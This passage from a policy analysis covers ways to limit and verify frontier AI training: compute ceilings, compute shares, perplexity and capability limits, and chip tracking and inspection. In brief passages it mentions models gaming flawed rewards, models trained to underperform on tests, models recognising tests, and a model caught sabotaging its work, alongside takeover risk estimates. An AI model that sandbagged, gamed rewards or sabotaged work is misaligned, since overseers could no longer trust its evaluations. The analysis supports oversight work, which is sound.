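Strong evidence for this view came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish added that the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10²⁶ threshold. Anthropic had supported that threshold in SB 53 as a starting point, but since June it has asked for 10²⁵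 instead, although it expects the change to cover more additional models of its own than of its rivals'.

The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same discussion that, because the claim says "most", Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. The largest models may therefore still need the most compute, but several very capable ones evidently fall under a threshold that lawmakers chose to identify frontier models.

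Ansari concludes that thresholds remain useful as a first filter, provided that regulators also test what models can do. That is a reasonable defence of a reporting threshold, but a ceiling needs a different one, because it works only if nobody can build a dangerous model below it. Blocking harmless models above it is a drawback, but doesn't defeat its purpose. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback and set their ceiling low, arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that a ceiling that is too high could be catastrophic.

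### Shares of a company's compute

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests regulating how companies divide up the chips they have. Each frontier company would devote at least 70 percent of its compute to inference for outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable, including training, experiments and AI systems that work as researchers.

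The inference minimum lets companies keep earning money. The safety minimum depends on publication because an outsider would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and much work is both. If a company uses its published-research quota to improve its models, it pays for the computing and its competitors get the results free. However, researchers may avoid running safety experiments on their company's best methods because publication would reveal those methods. The group therefore suggests starting at around 5 percent, allowing auditors to approve some redactions, and raising the minimum only if the published work helps safety more than capabilities.

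To project the effect, the group assumes the minimums begin when AI can fully automate software engineering. It also assumes spillover from safety research is worth another 5 percent, so companies have the equivalent of 10 percent of their compute for capabilities. In its model, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group considers this a serious drawback because it thinks time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help with safety work.

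A rough calculation shows why a fixed share buys limited time. Suppose that a company now spends half of its compute on developing models and has to cut this to the equivalent of 10 percent. Its development compute falls fivefold, but then resumes growing as the company buys more chips. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the example above, the delay is

ln 5 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.6 years

or about seven months. (This leaves out the slower algorithmic progress that would follow from having less compute for experiments.) ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the same point from the other direction: each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so US companies could give up a large share and lose less of their lead than people expect. A rule that costs little ground also buys little time, unless the share keeps shrinking.

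Unlike a FLOP ceiling, the minimums restrict reinforcement learning, internal inference and large training runs, since all of them draw on the same 5 percent. A company could exploit the external inference category by selling computing to a friendly firm, having that firm generate training data, and buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' use of the models. The minimums don't restrict a new developer that distils a frontier model or builds on a free one, unless the law also covers that developer.

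### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed basing limits on the quality of the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in AI comes mostly from getting better at predicting, or equivalently compressing, a very large body of data. Perplexity measures this ability. A tester gives the model text that was not in its training data and notes the probability p that the model assigned to each token, a word or piece of a word, before seeing it. Over N tokens,

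log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p)

Engineers also call this number the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. At a log-perplexity of 0.69, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI gave up some commercial secrecy to publish its models' scores. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason productively in steps. A model that scored about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, and says the earlier ones were hard to foresee.

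He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He did not name a level or a date, Business Standard reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

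Perplexity has two advantages over compute as the basis for a limit. Better training algorithms and cleaner data lower perplexity, so a regulator would not have to revise the limit each time developers learned to do more with the same number of operations. Developers also track the loss throughout the main training run, so they could stop when they reached the limit.

The measure leaves out most of what happens after that run. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of several OpenAI models, which uses capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

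| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost equal losses, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the proposal, that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. A perplexity limit set in 2023 could therefore have allowed nearly three years of progress.

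Kaplan also thinks a limit could make models less safe. Developers who could not improve the main training run would rely more on reinforcement learning, and flawed rewards can teach a model to chase its score or pursue goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's automated tests found somewhat less misaligned behaviour in its larger recent models, with scores falling from 3.19 for its smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that larger models are safer, because they are also better at recognising a test, as Kaplan acknowledges. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) identifies a second problem with limiting this stage alone, which is that developers could spend the waiting time on better training methods.

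Pachocki had conceded much of this. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that he listed four weaknesses: the score is hard to compare across companies, it doesn't correspond to any useful task, it doesn't reflect step-by-step reasoning, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Near that lowest score, small improvements in the score would mean large improvements in ability, so a regulator would need increasingly precise measurements.

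Comparison may be the most awkward of these for a law. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it would be unlikely to give competitors. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. A regulator could keep a secret test set and measure loss per character instead. But a developer could still worsen its model's score by leaving out training data that resembled the test, without making the model less capable elsewhere.

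### Measured capability and assessed risk

A limit on capability would apply however a developer achieved it, including by reinforcement learning or distillation. The usual candidate for a measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which a perplexity limit would have missed.

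But developers can run most of these tests only once a model exists. A law could require tests at intervals during training, but testing a partly trained model may reveal little about what it will do after reinforcement learning. Scores also depend on how much inference compute the testers allow and what tools they give the model. Ansari notes that a modest model can become a powerful agent when software lets it use tools and keep a memory. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking whether hidden abilities emerge.

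Capability is still only a proxy for danger, and the AI Futures Project would ideally limit danger directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible catastrophe over the coming period, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's example, AI development at full speed would take 1.5 years to go from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts at nearly everything. The chance of an AI takeover would be 75 percent. Regulation might reduce that chance to 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, the group estimates that a 40 percent total risk works out to an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

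Those numbers are guesses, but one can check that they fit together. If each company has an independent 1 percent risk every month, the chance that at least one causes a takeover within 17 months is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40 percent

If a slowdown spread the same progress over 30 months, the ceiling would have to be about 0.6 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent. The group admits that even 1 percent is enormous. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

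A risk ceiling would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model caught sabotaging its work. But it would depend entirely on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press assessors for low risk estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project points out that a rule on compute is harder to abuse, because it applies equally to every frontier company and a breach is easier to prove.

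### Choosing the level

FLOP is the only one of these quantities for which a drafter can readily work out how long a given level would last. Take the earlier example, in which danger begins at 100 times the effective compute of the largest known run, or 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with present methods. If algorithms improve by a factor a each year, a fixed ceiling C holds for

t = ln(5 × 10²⁸ ÷ C) ÷ ln a

years before someone can build a dangerous model under it.

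| Fixed ceiling | Lasts if algorithms improve threefold a year | Lasts if they improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest known run | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.8 years | 4.7 years |

Every tenfold cut in the ceiling adds 2.1 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. Even their very low ceiling would not last that long in this example, which helps explain why their agreement also restricts research. Low ceilings might last longer than the table shows, since some algorithmic gains appear only in large runs.

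A lower limit also affects many more people. With the earlier round numbers for chip speed and run length, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 290 chips, which a university or a medium-sized company might have, and a run of 10²² FLOP takes about three.

A law that pauses training at "the present level" has to specify whose level, because developers are not all at the same one. If the ceiling equals the largest run on record, a company whose best models took 10²⁶ FLOP can still scale up fivefold, which is about a year of growth at the recent rate. Capping each company at its own largest run would prevent that growth, but it would reward whichever company had spent the most before the law passed.

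### Banning, licensing or slowing

A ban requires the least judgement from officials and is the fastest limit to impose. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a temporary pause with almost no preparation, for instance by requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers. Companies might generate training data for use after the pause, and their engineers would keep making inference cheaper, but no one could do frontier training. The group sees this as a stopgap until the government sets up compute shares or another system that lets training resume.

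Licensing allows a run if the developer meets certain conditions. Scher and colleagues use it only for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Dario Amodei would use something like it at the frontier itself. His November essay sets out five principles for a federal law, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail. Companies at or near the frontier would have to:

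- assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and disclose serious incidents
- submit to tests and audits by a government agency or an approved outside body
- admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's
- wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation
- meet safety and security standards that become stricter as models become more capable.

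Under the second and fifth principles, the authorities could block training as well as release. Amodei proposes no ceiling on compute. The waiting period limits the use of AI in AI research, and a regulator could extend it. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm caused by carelessness.

These principles go further than the transparency laws that Anthropic supported earlier. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already concluded that transparency was no longer enough. But Amodei does not yet give the conditions for a licence, which would determine how strict it is. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He argues that the big companies already test their models, so a duty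 to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences.

Slowing permits growth, but at a chosen rate. For a FLOP ceiling, the rule is

yearly change in the ceiling = desired growth in effective compute ÷ algorithmic progress

Suppose the government wants effective compute to grow fivefold a year instead of 15-fold. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the ceiling on training compute can rise by a factor of about 1.7 each year. If they improve tenfold, the ceiling has to halve each year to meet the same target. In that case, a law that froze training compute would allow faster progress than the government intended.

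### Lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve

Holding capability constant means setting desired growth to 1, so the ceiling has to fall by the full rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP must fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. If they improve tenfold a year, it must fall to 10²⁵ after one year and 10²³ after three. About 29 of the chips in the example could perform 10²³ FLOP in 100 days. The two rates require monthly cuts of about 9 percent and 17 percent, respectively.

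Errors in a statute's assumed rate of algorithmic progress compound each year. If the statute lowers the ceiling threefold a year but algorithms improve tenfold, the effective compute of the largest legal run grows by a factor of 3.3 each year and is 37 times too high after three years. With the rates reversed, the ceiling would be 37 times stricter than necessary after three years. Published estimates of algorithmic progress span more than this range, so a fixed schedule will probably be either too loose or too strict.

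Combining a schedule with measurement would therefore make sense. The law could lower the ceiling automatically by a cautious factor, and an agency could correct it each year by testing how much compute developers need to reach a fixed capability. The automatic reduction is important because legislatures are slow. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and by June 2026 Anthropic was asking for a threshold ten times lower. Scher and colleagues would leave changes to the parties to their agreement, led by a council of the United States and China. Few governments would have to agree to a revision, but either of those two could block it.

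Some proposals would instead allow limits to rise. Pachocki would let developers pass each perplexity limit once they could monitor models well enough. The AI Futures Project would measure capabilities regularly and adjust the compute shares in either direction. Making the end of a restriction depend on safety work gives companies a reason to do that work, but also a reason to declare success early, so someone else has to judge whether they have met the condition.

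### The voluntary delays of 2026

OpenAI suspended training in September, and Anthropic postponed the start of its run by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. These decisions offer some evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of a slowdown. According to UA.News, Amodei attributed Anthropic's delay to the need for better security and alignment, not to any incident, and said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

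The company used the time to transfer dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. It fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Smaller-scale research continued throughout, so the delay did not freeze progress.

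Developers can evidently postpone a large run at short notice, but this gains little time. At 15-fold annual growth, effective compute increases by a factor of about 1.4 in six weeks, and research that continues during the delay will recover some of that increase.

The cost of a delay is harder to judge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November and went public ten days later. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the day it announced the delay, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. A short postponement costs little at first because the company keeps selling its existing models. Most of the cost comes later, when the next model is released late. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

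The same commentary objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. It still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for the run to go ahead.

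## Checking that a training limit is kept

A limit on training runs restrains a company only if someone can detect when the company exceeds it. Existing laws provide no way to do this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. Developers have little reason to lie about a figure that only triggers paperwork, but they would have a strong reason to lie if it determined whether they could train their next model.

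An inspector has to find the chips, bring them into known data centres, establish what they are computing, and look for chips that nobody declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), whose title refers to the graphics processors that do most AI work, derives a similar list from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. New chips must therefore go only to monitored sites, inspectors must find existing chips anywhere else, and monitored chips must not do forbidden work. The paper sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements under these three requirements. It concludes that as the forbidden training run gets smaller, finding hidden chips is the first requirement that can no longer be met.

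### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. An inspector can use the manufacturers' production and sales records to follow each chip through packaging and shipping to the building where it ends up. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments this way. For existing chips, inspectors would rely mostly on owners' declarations. A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. Ansari rates registries as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no new science.

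Someone also has to check the registry against reality. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe methods that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, could introduce within about a year. One is to pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The burden would be small, since data centres already swap out chips that fail. If 5 percent of the registered chips have gone missing, the chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one of them is

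1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

A sample of 60 chips is enough whether the registry lists ten thousand or ten million. To catch a 1 percent loss with the same confidence, the agency would have to request about 300. The inspector can use a late or absent chip to decide where to go next, though it doesn't prove a violation.

Location checks cost even less. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers using a cryptographic key that no other chip has. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that writing the chip software would cost under $1 million and running the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible",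 but Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

These location checks begin only once a chip is installed and online, and they don't show what it is computing. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest rating to location tracking built into secure hardware. Ansari rates a software version as near-term but agrees that a strongly tamper-resistant version still needs research.

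Congress may soon require similar checks. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that in early December 2026, leaders of both chambers agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) finds that the version a House committee passed in March requires either location checks or site audits, that audits need only be "periodic", and that the government has a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that inspections work only if they come at random or at very short notice. A bigger gap for a training limit is that the bill covers chips sent abroad but not those in American data centres.

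### Bringing the chips into known data centres

Inspectors can't visit every office with a few AI chips, so the draft agreement from MIRI would gather chips into monitored facilities. It sets the monitoring threshold at 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of computing power. None of the other seven proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared includes this step. Barnett and colleagues rate it medium, meaning it would take significant effort in practice. Gathering the chips makes the later steps much simpler, because inspectors can count them in one place and, as a last resort, cut the power to all of them at once. Inspectors may also recover a missing chip, which makes mistakes easier to repair than under a research ban, where nobody can recall an algorithm once it is published.

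Physical inspection works today. The inspector compares the serial numbers on a random sample of machines with the registry, and the site fails if the count is wrong, a serial number isn't in the registry or a machine doesn't run. But in 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with a smuggling scheme that included staging an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm the identity of everyone who receives them and to test that the equipment works.

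The main constraint is staff. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security for fiscal 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald expect a shortfall even if Congress grants it. They suggest accrediting private auditors and using video between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings. Avellar and Grunewald consider video less effective than a visit, partly because AI can now generate convincing footage.

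### Establishing what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work takes. Software can use these records to sort jobs. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, in data centres where nobody was trying to fool them. If one job in a thousand is a large training run, and a classifier mislabels 5 percent of those runs and 5 percent of other jobs, it wrongly flags about 50 jobs for every large run it catches. Inspectors could use it to choose which jobs to examine but would need other evidence to accuse anyone. Training may also become harder to distinguish from inference as developers change how they build models.

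Network monitoring could provide some of that evidence. The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, and a device attached to the cables can record the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would capture this traffic in a form both sides could trust and check later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes combining network taps, power sensors and reruns of part of the declared work, so that inspectors don't have to rely on one instrument. A small group of engineers is building such equipment, according to *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026). But in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) still expects methods for checking chip use to need significant research.

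Another method requires the developer to prove how it trained the model. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and a record of the data used. The inspector picks a few intervals, reruns them from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the results agree. If they don't, the developer didn't carry out the run it declared. The inspector can also compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in that time and ask about any gap. Ansari finds that the existing protocols are neither provably secure nor practical for frontier runs.

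The most ambitious proposal is a counter inside the chip. In one design, thousands of small security circuits each permit a limited number of operations before needing a new authorisation. 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. A second design puts a single supervising processor in a sealed enclosure next to the chip. A third adapts the performance counters that H100s already have. This is the cheapest option and, in Ansari's view, the easiest to defeat.

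Nobody has built a working prototype of the first two. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the world's chips have the feature. A programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and 2035. In the earlier example with threefold algorithmic progress, a training freeze holds off the danger level for only 4.2 years, so counters would arrive too late to verify it.

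### Inspectors inside the company

Human inspectors could start much sooner. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside both countries' leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but not change them. They could also walk through the data centres and question staff. According to Choussat and Khoja, much of the necessary monitoring already exists, because companies log their experiments and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. AI systems could search the records for anything suspicious.

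Inspectors with this access could check rules that a sensor on a cable can't. They could see which skills a company is training into a model, how long its AI agents work without supervision, and how much compute it uses for automated research. That would make it feasible to enforce a limit on reinforcement learning, or the AI Futures Project's rule on how companies divide their compute.

The drawback is that rivals see almost everything. Choussat and Khoja reply that rivals already see much of it, since researchers change jobs and states can bribe insiders or break into networks. That is a fair description of the recent past but a weak basis for a treaty, because a company that has just moved its most sensitive models to restricted computers, as Anthropic has, would give up protection it paid for. They also cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads.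 Inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build them, but they might learn how to build a model by reading a company's training code.

Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, which is some evidence that people can do this kind of work over the long term. But Barnett and colleagues rated in-house auditors medium, one grade below periodic visits to data centres, so whole-lab inspection may take longer to organise than its supporters expect.

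The table compares the main methods. The maturity grades are Ansari's, except for network taps and whole-lab inspection.

| Method | What it can establish | What it exposes | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Which chips are present | Equipment and layout | Usable now |
| Cloud records | Who used how many chips, and when | Customers' activity | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Ownership | Near-term |
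| Software location check | Roughly where a working chip is | Location | Near-term |
| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Little, if the design succeeds | Early designs |
| Proof of training | Whether a run went as declared | Model and data, unless a neutral cluster does the check | Needs research |
| On-chip counter | How much a chip has computed | Total use | Needs research |
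| Whole-lab inspection | Nearly everything at a declared company | Nearly everything | Usable now, if governments agree |

### Looking for hidden capacity

All of these methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. The IAEA learned in Iraq that relying on declared sites is dangerous, because its inspections of them missed a secret nuclear weapons programme.

Proposals for AI agreements have the same bias. Koopmanschap and Barten list 15 kinds of policy for keeping monitored chips within the rules, 11 for controlling new chips and only eight for detecting hidden chips. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre, contains none of the eight, and neither does the "pause button" that Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed the same year.

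Sales records set a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to small firms that have no reason to hide them.

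Satellite images can help find large data centres, but small ones are harder to spot. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In the one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because many ordinary businesses use 100 kilowatts around the clock.

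These results assume that nobody has tried to conceal the site. If somebody has, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They relied on public evidence, so intelligence agencies may do better. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects. He also points out that inspectors can make a small secret site less useful by reviewing the code of every training run at the large known sites. If a secret team discovers a better algorithm, it can't use it at a large known site without an inspector noticing that the method is new.

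### From a FLOP ceiling to a number of chips

How hard the search is depends on how many chips a forbidden run needs. With the round numbers assumed earlier (10¹⁵ operations per second, used at 40 percent), one H100 working for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.59 million ≈ 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing a ceiling by this number gives how many chips are needed to reach that ceiling in a month. The third column assumes a newer chip that is 2.5 times as fast, roughly the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

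| Ceiling | H100s for a month | Newer chips for a month | Power for the H100s | Finding the site if nobody conceals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 96,000 | 39,000 | 96 MW | Likely |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,600 | 3,900 | 10 MW | At the limit of what satellites reliably find |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 960 | 390 | 1 MW | Hard |
| 10²³ FLOP | 96 | 39 | 0.1 MW | Close to impossible from outside |

Cutting the ceiling tenfold also cuts the number of chips needed to exceed it tenfold. If the ceiling falls from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, a violator no longer needs a building with a distinctive cooling system and can use one that resembles a hotel. At the rates of algorithmic progress used earlier, the ceiling has to fall that far within one to two years to hold capability constant, so a government that relies on satellites has about that long to find another way to detect violations.

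Four of the eight proposals set a ceiling on training. *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP, which nearly a million H100s would take a month to reach. The pause-button proposal sets its limit at 10²⁵ FLOP and MIRI's draft at 10²⁴. MIRI's limit is the strictest and so the hardest to police from outside, which may be why its draft is the one that gathers chips into monitored facilities. *A Narrow Path* also caps processing speed at 10¹⁹ operations per second. If that cap applies to a whole cluster, it is much tighter than the training limit, because the roughly 10,000 H100s it allows, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

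The other two problems get harder more slowly. Inspectors track and monitor chips one at a time, so a lower ceiling makes the method more expensive, but it still works. Secret chip factories could eventually become practical if very small training runs were dangerous, but a factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Developers are also getting better at training one model across distant sites. A government can counter this by reducing the size of cluster it allows without monitoring and limiting the memory of those clusters.

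### One government or two

A government that checks companies on its own territory can do without most of the unfinished technology, because it can demand records, enter buildings and prosecute executives who lie. Ansari matches 20 mechanisms to different settings and finds that domestic regulation can work with cloud records, customer identity checks, workload classification and licensing, most of which are usable now. Officials already regulate computing at the small scale this requires. According to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*, a US export rule of 16 November 2026 requires chip suppliers to get permission to sell to data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips.

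Employees may be the best safeguard of all. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests the same for AI, along with regular statements from several employees in different departments that no forbidden work is under way. Suppose that 200 people know about an illegal training run and that each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

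1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If the project belongs to a state that imprisons people who talk, the figure for each person might be 0.1 percent, and the chance falls to 18 percent. (Both figures are guesses, and colleagues influence one another, so the contrast matters more than the numbers.)

Between distrustful states, the cheapest method is much less effective, and the strongest substitutes are the least mature. Ansari finds that a treaty with many members would rely on on-chip counters, proof of training, remote off-switches and physical inspection. Choussat and Khoja would answer that inspectors can replace the missing technology. That depends on whether the United States and China would rather share their companies' secrets than wait for technology that protects them, and neither government has said it would.

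Ansari asks only that inspectors be able to see afterwards that someone has tried to tamper with the hardware. A state with a good laboratory can probably break into a single chip, but breaking into thousands is impractical. Ansari also recommends starting with domestic rules and adding agreements between states later, as nuclear arms control grew from American and Soviet deals. The AI Futures Project also thinks it may be good to start with domestic rules.

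A treaty would also need a way to follow up suspicions. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse, though no member has ever demanded one.

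## Restricting the manufacture of AI chips

Inspectors checking a training limit have more chips to watch every month, because factories keep making them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which analyses a hypothetical pause between the United States and China, finds that this growth makes cheating easier. Computing power keeps rising even if both sides comply, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frontier, which the pause holds fixed. The stock of computing power has recently grown by a factor of 2.6 a year. At that rate, a state that diverted 1 percent of the world's chips two years into a pause would get nearly seven times as much computing power as it would have on the first day.

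A limit on manufacture would slow or stop this growth. On its own, it would restrain training only after a delay, because developers can move chips from other work to training. A government therefore also has to decide what to do about existing chips. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed replacing existing chips with ones that can run models but are impractical for training new models.

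### Where a government could intervene

AMD is Nvidia's main competitor in chip design. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei among the companies that now design their own chips. Nvidia's share of the inference chip market had nevertheless risen to 74 percent by July, according to Huxiu's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026).

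The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers using ASML machines that each cost around $400 million and take 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship. A single German firm, Zeiss, supplies the machines' mirrors.

The finished processor then goes to a packaging plant, which mounts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Only three firms make this memory, which delivers data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Koopmanschap and Barten find that no other company can package frontier AI chips at TSMC's scale and yield.

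| Stage | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors for lithography | Zeiss | Only supplier |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | Only supplier |
| Printing the circuits | TSMC | About 90% of the most advanced AI chips |
| Packaging | TSMC | No alternative of similar scale |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | These three make all of it |
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and others | Nvidia has 74% of inference chips |

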